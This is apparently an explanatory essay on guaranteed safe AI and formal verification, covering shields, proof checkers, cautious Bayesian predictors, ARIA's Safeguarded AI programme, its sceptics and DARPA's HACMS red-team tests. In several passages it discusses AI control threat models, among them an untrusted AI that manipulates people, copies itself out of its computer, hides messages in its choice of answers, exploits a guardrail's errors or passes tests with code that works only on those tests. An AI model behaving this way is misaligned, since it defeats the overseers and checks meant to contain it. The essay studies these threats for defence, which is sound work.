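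A classical shield comes from a trusted synthesis algorithm. In guaranteed safe AI, the AI can use any method to produce the controller and the certificate, and the trusted part only checks them. Black-box Simplex already does this on a small scale, since its decision module checks plans that it did not make.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned the idea into a research programme for the British agency ARIA, which has since refocused the programme on assurance tools and cybersecurity. In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems search for proofs, train controllers that are easy to verify, and help experts write the model and specification. Teams of people audit the model, and the proof checker is formally verified.

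### Why checking is easier than finding

The 20 inspections in the storm example can turn out in $11^{20}$ ways, or nearly 700 billion billion, so nobody could test the repair program on all of them. The certificate replaces those tests with two subtractions, which would be the same for 20,000 substations.

Finding the formula takes more thought. It has to give each uninspected substation more weight than all the switches it could reveal. The number of known broken switches doesn't work because it can rise after an inspection, and the plain total $x + y$ fails for the same reason. Realistic systems have many interacting variables, and there may be no obvious way to find a formula for them.

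Mathematical proofs in general are also much harder to find than to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, but a checker only has to read the one it is given. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a checker for the proof language MetaMath that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. They also explain how AI can speed up the search by suggesting intermediate goals. If a proof amounts to 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. An AI that guesses the right halfway point leaves two searches of 20 choices each, with about 2.1 million candidates in all.

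Researchers have already trained AI systems to find certificates like $V$. For systems that move continuously, the counterpart of $V$ is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system is stable. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) notes that the standard tools for finding these functions work on small polynomial systems but fail beyond a few variables. The paper trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to guess the function from the system's equations. Any system that has one Lyapunov function has infinitely many, so an external verifier checks each guess directly instead of comparing it with a known answer. In one setting, the transformer gets 50 guesses and succeeds if at least one is valid. Bad guesses do no harm as long as the verifier rejects them. *SLyM* (2026) had a language model propose the terms of the formula while an optimizer set the coefficients.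 On systems from the control literature, this method found acceptable functions that differ from the published ones.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies a similar method to hardware designs with specifications in temporal logic. A very small neural network serves as $V$, and a solver searches for any step of the design on which the network's value does not decrease as required. If the solver finds one, that step becomes new data for another round of training. If the solver proves that there is none, the design meets its specification. *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) used the same kind of check to prove that loops in programs eventually end.

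Checking a certificate is not trivial when the AI supplies only a formula or a neural network. A solver must then prove that the certificate's value falls on every possible step of the system, which gets harder as the certificate grows. This is one reason to prefer tiny networks and compact formulas. The claim that checking takes little computation is safest when the AI writes out every step of the proof, because the checker then only has to follow the steps.

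### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want such checks built into hardware. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis and in which a program comes with a proof that it will meet a given specification. They propose chips that run only such programs, and want drones, DNA synthesizers and chip factories to contain secure hardware that checks for compliance. They call these hardware checks provable contracts. Meta-contracts would govern how people may change the contracts, for example by a specified vote.

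Some proponents of guaranteed safe AI give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would not release the virus's design, data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI, and neither the laboratory's synthesizer nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The attack would fail if any one of these checks held.

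People decide on the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would convert these into ordinary code. Dalrymple's plan instead keeps neural networks as controllers and trains them to be verifiable.

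Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is a good reason not to rely on a system that has no safety proof, but it doesn't follow that anyone can find the proof for a safe system, or that the formal description of the hardware is complete.

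The description of the hardware matters greatly because an attacker may target the machine instead of the mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys. They list proving that such sensors catch every physically possible attack as an open challenge, and they acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the sensors deliberately to disable a device. The plan also assumes that governments can make all sufficiently powerful hardware follow the same rules.

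### A cautious predictor

In a 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argued that a confidently wrong prediction about harm is one mistake people can't risk from a superintelligent AI. He proposed considering many theories of the world at once and taking seriously those that predict harm, so his approach doesn't need a single correct world model.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain this using the analogy of a committee. Every member has a theory that fits the data, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. But if the committee rejects any action that its most pessimistic member considers too risky, no action it accepts has a true risk above the limit. Since some theories fit the data better than others, a Bayesian version weights each theory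 $\tau$ by its posterior probability, which combines the theory's initial plausibility with how well it predicted the data $D$.

Suppose three theories have posteriors of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the risk of an action under them is 1%, 2% and 30%, respectively. The weighted average is 4.2%, so a filter that uses the average with a 5% limit would allow the action. The cautious filter instead uses the highest risk under any plausible theory, where a theory is plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The third theory is excluded if $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives a bound of 2%, but included if $\alpha = 0.05$, which raises the bound to 30%, so the filter blocks the action.

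With $S_\alpha$ for the set of plausible theories, $\tau^*$ for the true one and $a$ for the action, the theorem is

$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*, D) \ \le\ \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau, D)$

This bound holds at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. The theorem doesn't require independent data, so the agent may keep changing its behaviour as it learns. But the condition can be strict. If the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000 and the designer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, and a theory with a posterior of about one in 20,000 can then block an action. If the true theory has a prior of zero, the bound fails.

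The same paper tests the idea on a game that mimics a conflict between profit and safety, with ten actions and up to 25 turns, which explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, a filter with $\alpha$ near 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1 it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a filter that used the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. At a limit of 10% per action, explosions were frequent even with a filter that knew the true theory, because risk accumulates over repeated actions, which also undermines simple probabilistic shields. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

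The calculation also needs exact posteriors, which are usually infeasible to compute. A neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing the agent from learning to exploit the network's errors as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the network into a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions but has no goals. It would block another AI's actions when the estimated risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and treats the predictor as complementary to assurance of the whole system.

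Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider whether the predictor itself could be dangerous. Its training never rewards it for what its predictions bring about. It also learns from a text that someone made a claim, and has to infer separately whether the claim is true. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to compare the risk with that of staying silent. If the difference is too large, it withholds the answer and can trigger a fallback. The main theorem says that

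$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \ \le\ C \cdot R$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both are small, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It also sets aside adversarial queries and the safety of agents that use the predictor. For a gatekeeper this is a serious gap, because a capable policy looking for a way past it would produce exactly such queries.

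### What the proposals trust and assume

| Proposal | What people must trust | What the proof covers | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | The synthesized shield and its sensors | No policy can violate the specification in the model | The model covers reality; every action passes through the shield |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The checker, the monitor and the backup | This controller meets the specification in the world model, with certainty or within a probability bound | The audited model and specification are adequate |
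| Provable hardware | The checker and tamper-resistant devices | This program or action complies with its formal rules | The rules capture what is harmful; the hardware behaves as described; everyone has to use it |
| Cautious predictor | The estimates of posteriors and of harm | The true risk is below the bound, with high probability | The true theory was among the candidates; the estimates are accurate |
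| Disinterested predictor | The training process and the guardrail | Training rarely yields a dangerous predictor | $C$ and $R$ are small; the data reveal the relevant hazards |

The first three proposals keep the trusted part simple but depend on the model and the rules being correct. The predictors relax that requirement, since the truth only has to be among many candidates and the system may learn about harm from data. But people then have to trust a large learned system, which the simple checker was meant to avoid.

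### Where its holders would use it

In 2025, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, described the kind of AI the approach is meant for. It is too dangerous to interact with directly, because it might manipulate people, copy itself out of its computer or improve itself without supervision. But it can't discover and exploit new physics, which would let it act through effects that no world model includes. The aim is to contain such a system and still get useful work out of it, without having to give it good goals. She says the checker should also require proof that an answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can't hide a message in its choice of answer.

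Ammann restricts the approach to fields that are scientifically well understood and show little chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. She rules out chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Her scope is narrower than the 2024 paper's, which includes household robots, medical advice and geoengineering among its examples. In her view, the approach becomes general as the same workflow produces many narrow systems.

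Dalrymple's criteria for early demonstrations are similar. The science should be known, and the difficulty should come from the number of interacting parts. There should also be existing methods to compare with, and AI should be absent from the field today because it isn't reliable enough.

### Assurance between rivals

A certificate can also help parties who don't trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues note that countries could ratify several nuclear treaties partly because each side could verify that the others weren't diverting nuclear activities to military use. Rival companies or governments could likewise each run the checker on a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. Ammann's examples include proof that a computing cluster stayed within an agreed limit during training. Cryptographic methods could show this without revealing anything else about the training run. Test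 results are harder to share this way because outsiders must either trust the tester or see a lot of sensitive information.

The rivals would still have to agree on the model and the specification, and make sure that the system in use is the certified one. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to check the system, but acknowledges that this depends on hardware nobody has tampered with.

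Cost matters too, since rivals are tempted to skip expensive precautions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and verification methods exist, each new system will be much cheaper to verify, whereas developers must repeat a full set of tests every time. Cost could be decisive in Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, where players choose whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of greatest danger has passed. He estimates that people currently expect this approach to take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI, and on those terms no player wants an agreement. If the wait were under 15 years and the share above 5%, cooperation would become rational for each player as long as the others also cooperate. A certificate would help meet that condition if players could use it to confirm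 that the others were keeping the agreement.

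## The sceptics' case

A certificate helps rivals only if someone can produce one for the AI systems that worry them. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone can, though both value formal verification where it already works. Together, their objections pose a dilemma. Engineers can model nearly everything relevant in a closed domain such as a computer chip, but the gravest dangers of AI lie outside such domains. In an open domain, either the model omits something that could cause harm, so the proof doesn't apply, or it allows for so many possibilities that no useful action can be proved safe.

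The robot on the cliff illustrates the last possibility. Its shield works because the model limits the wind to one step. Suppose the engineers aren't sure about the wind and allow for gusts of up to four steps. The new model is sound, but a single gust can now blow the robot over the edge from any position, so the winning region is empty and the guarantee is vacuous.

### Dickson's argument

In 2024, Dickson argued against the near-term hopes of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. He reasons that a proof that a drone can never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money even without advanced AI, so if such proofs were remotely practical, examples should come to mind. He knows of none for any engineered system in the physical world, and he gives five reasons why.

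*Proofs apply to symbols, not to the world.* Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but the proof didn't cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer running it. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

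*The worst threats are too complex to model.* They involve people, so Dickson thinks a precise enough model would have to include human bodies and minds. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, we would have to know who will read it and where they will repeat it.

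Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state, and nobody has that data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

*AI won't help soon enough.* Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks most of the difficulty is in modelling and specification. Human experts have spent millions of hours on those problems without solving them, so he expects decisive help only from superintelligent AI, which would arrive too late. This is his weakest premise, because he considers vast numbers of AI systems working at human-expert level and says only that it isn't obvious they would be enough.

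*A proof doesn't show that a particular machine is the one it describes.* The owner of a device can't easily confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and the user of an online chatbot can't see which system is answering. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would require continual inspections. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, but this still depends on nobody having tampered with the hardware.

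One objection to Dickson is that guaranteed safe AI allows a bound on the probability of failure instead of certainty. He replies that a 1% bound means little against an adversary. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. His reply is right for threats where someone can keep trying, but for accidents, a probability bound is already the standard in commercial aviation.

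A more damaging reply concerns the models and the data. Dickson assumes that a proof about a complex system needs a detailed simulation of it, and Omohundro offers a weight on a spring as a counterexample. If $m$ is the mass, $k$ the stiffness of the spring, $x$ the distance from rest and $v$ the speed, then without friction the total energy

$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$

never changes. Since the first term can't be negative, it follows that at all times

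$|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$

If the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the system has at most 1 joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from rest. This limit can be calculated without simulating the weight's motion or measuring its exact starting position. Ammann likewise argues that a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, as long as safety follows from that.

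The reply shows that some proofs need less precision than Dickson asks for. It doesn't show that similarly simple limits exist for human behaviour or a large neural network, and another participant in the discussion with Omohundro thought such limits highly unlikely. In response, Omohundro proposed restricting what intelligent systems can do, without trying to predict their behaviour in detail.

### Hatfield-Dodds's charges

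Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that looks for bugs by running programs on randomly chosen inputs, and he declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Errors can enter between any two of these layers. He therefore says that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around", since someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

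In early 2025 he answered Ammann's defence of the approach more sharply. His main charge was that advocates argue for its feasibility in closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Much of that AI works in natural language. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different people.

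Ammann's position answers only part of this charge. She wants to contain AI that could manipulate people, but she would apply proofs to things like power grids. Another critic asked her how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Her design doesn't need one because people never interact with the AI directly. That is consistent, but it limits the AI to tasks with formally checkable answers. The same critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work those tasks make up. The answer matters because developers will be tempted to use unconstrained AI for the rest.

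Hatfield-Dodds also called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. In the discussion that followed *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), which proposed 14 projects to advance provable safety, Omohundro gave the example of computing $x - x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1, which is a sound over-approximation, but nearly useless. Splitting the input into ten parts narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1. With 20 variables, though, splitting each into ten parts would create $10^{20}$ cases.

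A critic in that discussion predicted that such bounds would become vacuous for a large language model. Omohundro replied that better methods keep track of how variables are related, and that he doesn't propose to bound the language model itself. Under his proposal, the model would have to write a simpler program and prove that program safe. The critic thought that requiring this for every potentially dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

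Hatfield-Dodds also argues that runtime monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This goes too far, because a conditional guarantee and a monitor that checks its conditions work well together, as in the storm example. But once the conditions fail, safety depends on the monitor noticing and the backup acting in time, and the original proof covers neither. One researcher who works on the approach accepted that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if proofs are only one layer of defence.

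### Designing systems so that proofs exist

Omohundro has two general answers to the sceptics. First, he argues that engineers can write programs whose behaviour is easy to prove, rather than try to verify whatever systems they happen to have. They can do this even though no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Second, he argues that a competent programmer already has an informal argument for why the code is correct. A formal proof tends to be 4 to 10 times as long as an informal one, so he thinks an AI could supply it with modest extra effort.

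Omohundro also argues, as he did in his paper with Tegmark, that capable attackers will exploit systems without proofs. He expects AI to make it easy to search for unusual inputs that nobody tested.

Needing proofs doesn't make them available, so his point about design is the stronger one. But it works best for things that engineers build, because they can simplify a program, but not its users' behaviour, to make proofs possible.

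Omohundro argued that the world's bridges, about five million of them, rarely fall because engineers follow tested rules, and proposed that a proof checker confirm that AI-designed bridges follow them too. A critic replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and called for formal models that cover whole classes of attack. Dickson considers such models out of reach for physical systems.

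### The bet on an unpickable lock

One of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying such projects should happen, not that they would. Another participant, apparently Goldhaber, accepted on these terms:

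- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the proof rules out mechanical picking, and someone has made at least three consistent copies.
- If such locks exist, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick them and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each side gives half its stake to charity.

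The lock design must allow at least a thousand secure keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against his opponent's $1,000, so the opponent would break even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning (about 9%). The opponent later put his chances below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within the previous six months and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work.

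As of early December 2026, the first deadline is less than four weeks away, and no verified lock appears to have been made public. Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. But he wins even if nobody tries, so a win would mainly show that nobody had demonstrated such a lock, not that one is impossible.

The bet also leaves "picking" undefined. One participant asked whether it would include a device that opened the lock by a method quite unlike traditional picking, and another replied that finding the right definition was a large part of the challenge. The same problem came up in the discussion of Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026). One reader argued that any lock must produce some measurable sign of its internal workings, and another that unpickable locks exist only if one limits the effort allowed. That lock's defeat doesn't affect the bet, which requires a formally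 verified design.

### Demonstrations by late 2026

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" in early 2025. A defender called this unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues' paper was less than a year old and Tegmark and Omohundro's was about a year and a half old. Funded projects were under way, and researchers had promised no major demonstrations for 2024. Several planned to work on concepts first and wait for AI to get better at formal mathematics and programming. That defence was reasonable at the time, but as of December 2026 Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is about two and a half years old and Tegmark and Omohundro's is more than three.

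In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That advance has come, and AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. But Lummis (2026), announcing a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, notes that the techniques behind the most impressive AI proofs in mathematics don't transfer directly to proving that software meets its specification. Dickson had already granted that AI would improve at proving things, so this progress doesn't refute his premises about models and data.

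Dickson's claim that there are no examples is too strong for physical systems. The safety controller that Kouskoulas and colleagues built for ACAS X has machine-checked proofs about aircraft in flight. But its simplifying assumptions fit his prediction that proofs would cover only rough approximations of the world, over short periods.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set a more direct test, which was to produce a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. ARIA's later shift toward assurance tools and cybersecurity makes that test less central. Certificates for hardware designs, shields in simulation and the ACAS X controller show that parts of the approach work, so it is unfair to call the components vaporware. But none of these examples involves a highly capable, untrusted AI doing useful work in the physical world behind a gatekeeper that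 checks its proofs, which makes the charge much harder to dismiss for the complete system.

### The points in dispute

Researchers on each side disagree about several more specific questions:

- Would formal methods do more good by securing software and hardware against AI than by constraining what AI does?
- Can synthesis and verification handle environments of realistic size?
- What should a system do when no controller can satisfy its specification?
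- Can anyone write down the safety requirement, for example for a DNA synthesizer, or for a program that mustn't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server?
- How much of a guarantee remains when the model is wrong?
- Does a more capable policy weaken the bound, and do any impossibility theorems settle the matter?
- Can shields work for language-model agents, which act through text and software tools?

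## The case for verifying infrastructure instead

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both value formal verification where it already works. Its strongest results are in software, and advocates of an infrastructure-first approach want to build on them by using proofs to secure the computers that AI runs on and the critical systems it might attack, such as power grids and water supplies. They would not try to bound an AI's actions in general.

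Requirements for infrastructure are easier to state. "No program in this partition can write to that partition's memory" describes a machine that engineers designed, so proving it doesn't require a model of human bodies or minds. Like a shield's guarantee, it also holds for any program, from a spreadsheet to a superhuman AI.

The defender also doesn't need the AI developer to cooperate. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems someone has put behind it. An electricity company that verifies its network software becomes harder for everyone to attack, including a model that has escaped from its developer and a criminal using an openly available model. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that hardened infrastructure is a public good with or without AI, but that superintelligence could make "arbitrarily paranoid amounts of hardening" worthwhile.

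The same methods can protect the computers that AI runs on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design meant to keep even the most capable governments from stealing a trained model. It divides the data centre into partitions and uses one-way data hardware and formally verified protocols between the partitions. These barriers should also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and software that stays fixed.

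In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published an expert survey on whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda published in July, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its reasons include that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor and may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. According to the agenda, verification can secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components but can't eliminate all risks.

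### DARPA's test on flying vehicles

Some of the best evidence that verified software can withstand a determined attacker comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on two aircraft: a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots.

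DARPA began by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the programme's vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The hackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, ending up with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and proved three properties of the whole system:

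- The software is memory safe, which rules out a large class of attacks that make a program read or write memory it shouldn't.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter.

The red team got another six weeks, again with the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

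The second phase came closer to the problem of containing an AI. The researchers added an unverified camera application, running on Linux, to the computer that handled communication with the ground. They isolated it with seL4, a formally verified microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what memory and devices each program can use. This time the red team started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights, so it could run any code there. In one test it attacked during flight and destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working, and the team never got out of its partition. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

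In the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any behaviour that would take the helicopter out of a defined area. The helicopter stayed inside even when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malware, or when a camera arrived with malware already installed. The geofence acts as a shield, and seL4 protects it from tampering. Verified infrastructure can therefore help keep a shield intact when other software on the same machine is hostile.

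A six-week attack by people is weak evidence of what a superhuman attacker could do, so we have to rely mostly on the proofs and their assumptions. DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that require physical access. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter, since the third property covers only messages that arrive. Fisher and colleagues also excluded weak passwords, untrustworthy users and side channels, which are indirect leaks of information from a running system.

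Verified software can fail through its assumptions too. Random testing of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, found bugs in a part the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. But after six CPU-years of such tests, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which the researchers could no longer find errors that produced wrong code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified, and that such systems can still have bugs.

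These methods were long rare because they took so much work. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Its proof has about 480,000 lines and took another 11 person-years, not counting nine spent improving the tools. Fisher and colleagues therefore advised engineers to verify only the code that a system's security depends on, and to write that code together with its proof, because existing code is harder to verify.

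AI has since weakened both pieces of advice. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs there that had gone unnoticed for years. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI could make verification widespread within years instead of decades, which would shift cyber risks strongly in favour of defenders.

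### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started with the more ambitious goal. Dalrymple originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. One part would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems.

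In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its next phase closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably select no team, because general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work, nearly a third of the programme's funding, went to the tools.

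ARIA then let its existing projects on physical systems run to completion but dropped the planned second round and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led HACMS.

Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction in the programme's May 2026 thesis. AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also acknowledges that one of its hypotheses, that dangerous dual-use AI "might not be made openly available", has proved false. If attackers can obtain such AI freely, a gatekeeper around somebody else's copy doesn't stop them.

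ARIA changed its plans because of timing and politics, before it had run the large demonstrations that could have settled whether gatekeepers work. Its decision supports the infrastructure-first position on practical grounds, but it isn't a finding that gatekeepers don't work, and it doesn't strengthen or weaken Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections.

When ARIA interviewed Dalrymple in 2025, his leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for links that once had their own wires. He preferred information technology because engineers there find out sooner whether something works, and he thought AI had left less time to make a difference. He also wanted AI companies to train their models with the programme's tools, which ARIA will release as open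 source. A model can sometimes pass tests with code that works only on those tests, while a proof has to cover every case.

The new thesis keeps much of the old design. Ammann plans to move from software to hardware, and then to fields such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For automated systems in those fields, she still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. This is close to the Simplex architecture. The new thesis drops the attempt to make such an arrangement the accepted condition for deploying powerful AI.

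A funding call that ran until July 2026 asked one group of teams to build and verify security-critical components and another to test them by attacking them. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the first track as open for applications on a rolling basis. Several of the programme's theory projects had closed by then, but others were still active, including one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. Ammann would count the programme as a success if it produced verified applications in important systems and a toolkit that made them possible. It is due to end in late 2027, which leaves about a year to do so.

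Even this narrower plan relies on AI agents to write most of the code and proofs. A proof checker can check the proofs whether or not the agents are trustworthy, and people would still review the specifications. But Ammann concedes that how much useful work the agents do will depend on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the open questions she lists for the programme is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

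### Harm without a break-in

Secure infrastructure doesn't constrain an AI that acts outside it, or one that uses it with permission. An AI could deceive people through ordinary messages, or hire them to do things it can't do itself, without exploiting any bug. The proof of the HACMS quadcopter's third property, for example, guarantees that the aircraft will act on commands from an AI that has stolen valid credentials or been given them by its operator. The geofence should still keep the aircraft inside its area, because it restricts what the aircraft does regardless of who gave the order. But the geofence is there only because somebody decided which actions to forbid, and somebody has to decide that even if the rest of the software is verified.

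Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to extend the infrastructure until an attacker can't avoid it. In their example of the AI-designed virus, every device the attackers need, from the DNA synthesizer to the drones, would require a proof of safety. Dickson objected that proving DNA safe would require simulating whole human bodies. A commenter on his post, *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, replied that the proposal was only to check whether someone is using the synthesizer to make something harmful.

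This answer is most convincing for attacks that need specialized equipment and much weaker for fraud and manipulation, which may need only an email account. Hardening infrastructure is attractive in practice mainly because it works without wide agreement, and this answer lacks that advantage. An electricity company that secures its network protects itself, even if no other company does the same. A laboratory that installs a checking synthesizer mostly protects other people, so it has less reason to pay for one, and an attacker can look for a laboratory that hasn't installed one.

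## Can synthesis scale?

The geofence on DARPA's helicopter had to keep one aircraft inside one area. A shield for a crowded environment has to allow for every combination of positions that the objects in it could take. If ten objects move on a grid of 100 cells, there are

$100^{10} = 10^{20}$

joint positions. Current shields handle models with billions of states, and this one is tens of billions of times larger. An eleventh object would multiply it by another 100. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

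The specification is a source of complexity separate from the environment. The rule "no two objects ever share a cell" stays short however many objects there are, but a short LTL formula about the order of events can require an enormous controller even in a very simple environment. A method that reduces the complexity from one source often does not reduce it from the other.

### The size of the model

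A large state count doesn't always make synthesis slow, because synthesis tools rarely list states one by one. Many use binary decision diagrams, which store a set of states as a compressed formula. For example, the formula "Object 1 is not in cell 5" covers 99% of the $10^{20}$ positions but mentions only one object. In *Supervisory Control for Dynamic Feature Configuration in Product Lines* (2022), an ordinary PC took roughly 0.3 seconds to synthesize a supervisor for an automotive model with about $10^{20}$ states.

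The compression works best when the parts of a system are mostly independent, but the rule against sharing a cell makes each object's possible positions depend on where all the others are. If a diagram reads the ten positions in turn, then before the last one it must distinguish about 1.9 trillion possible sets of nine occupied cells.

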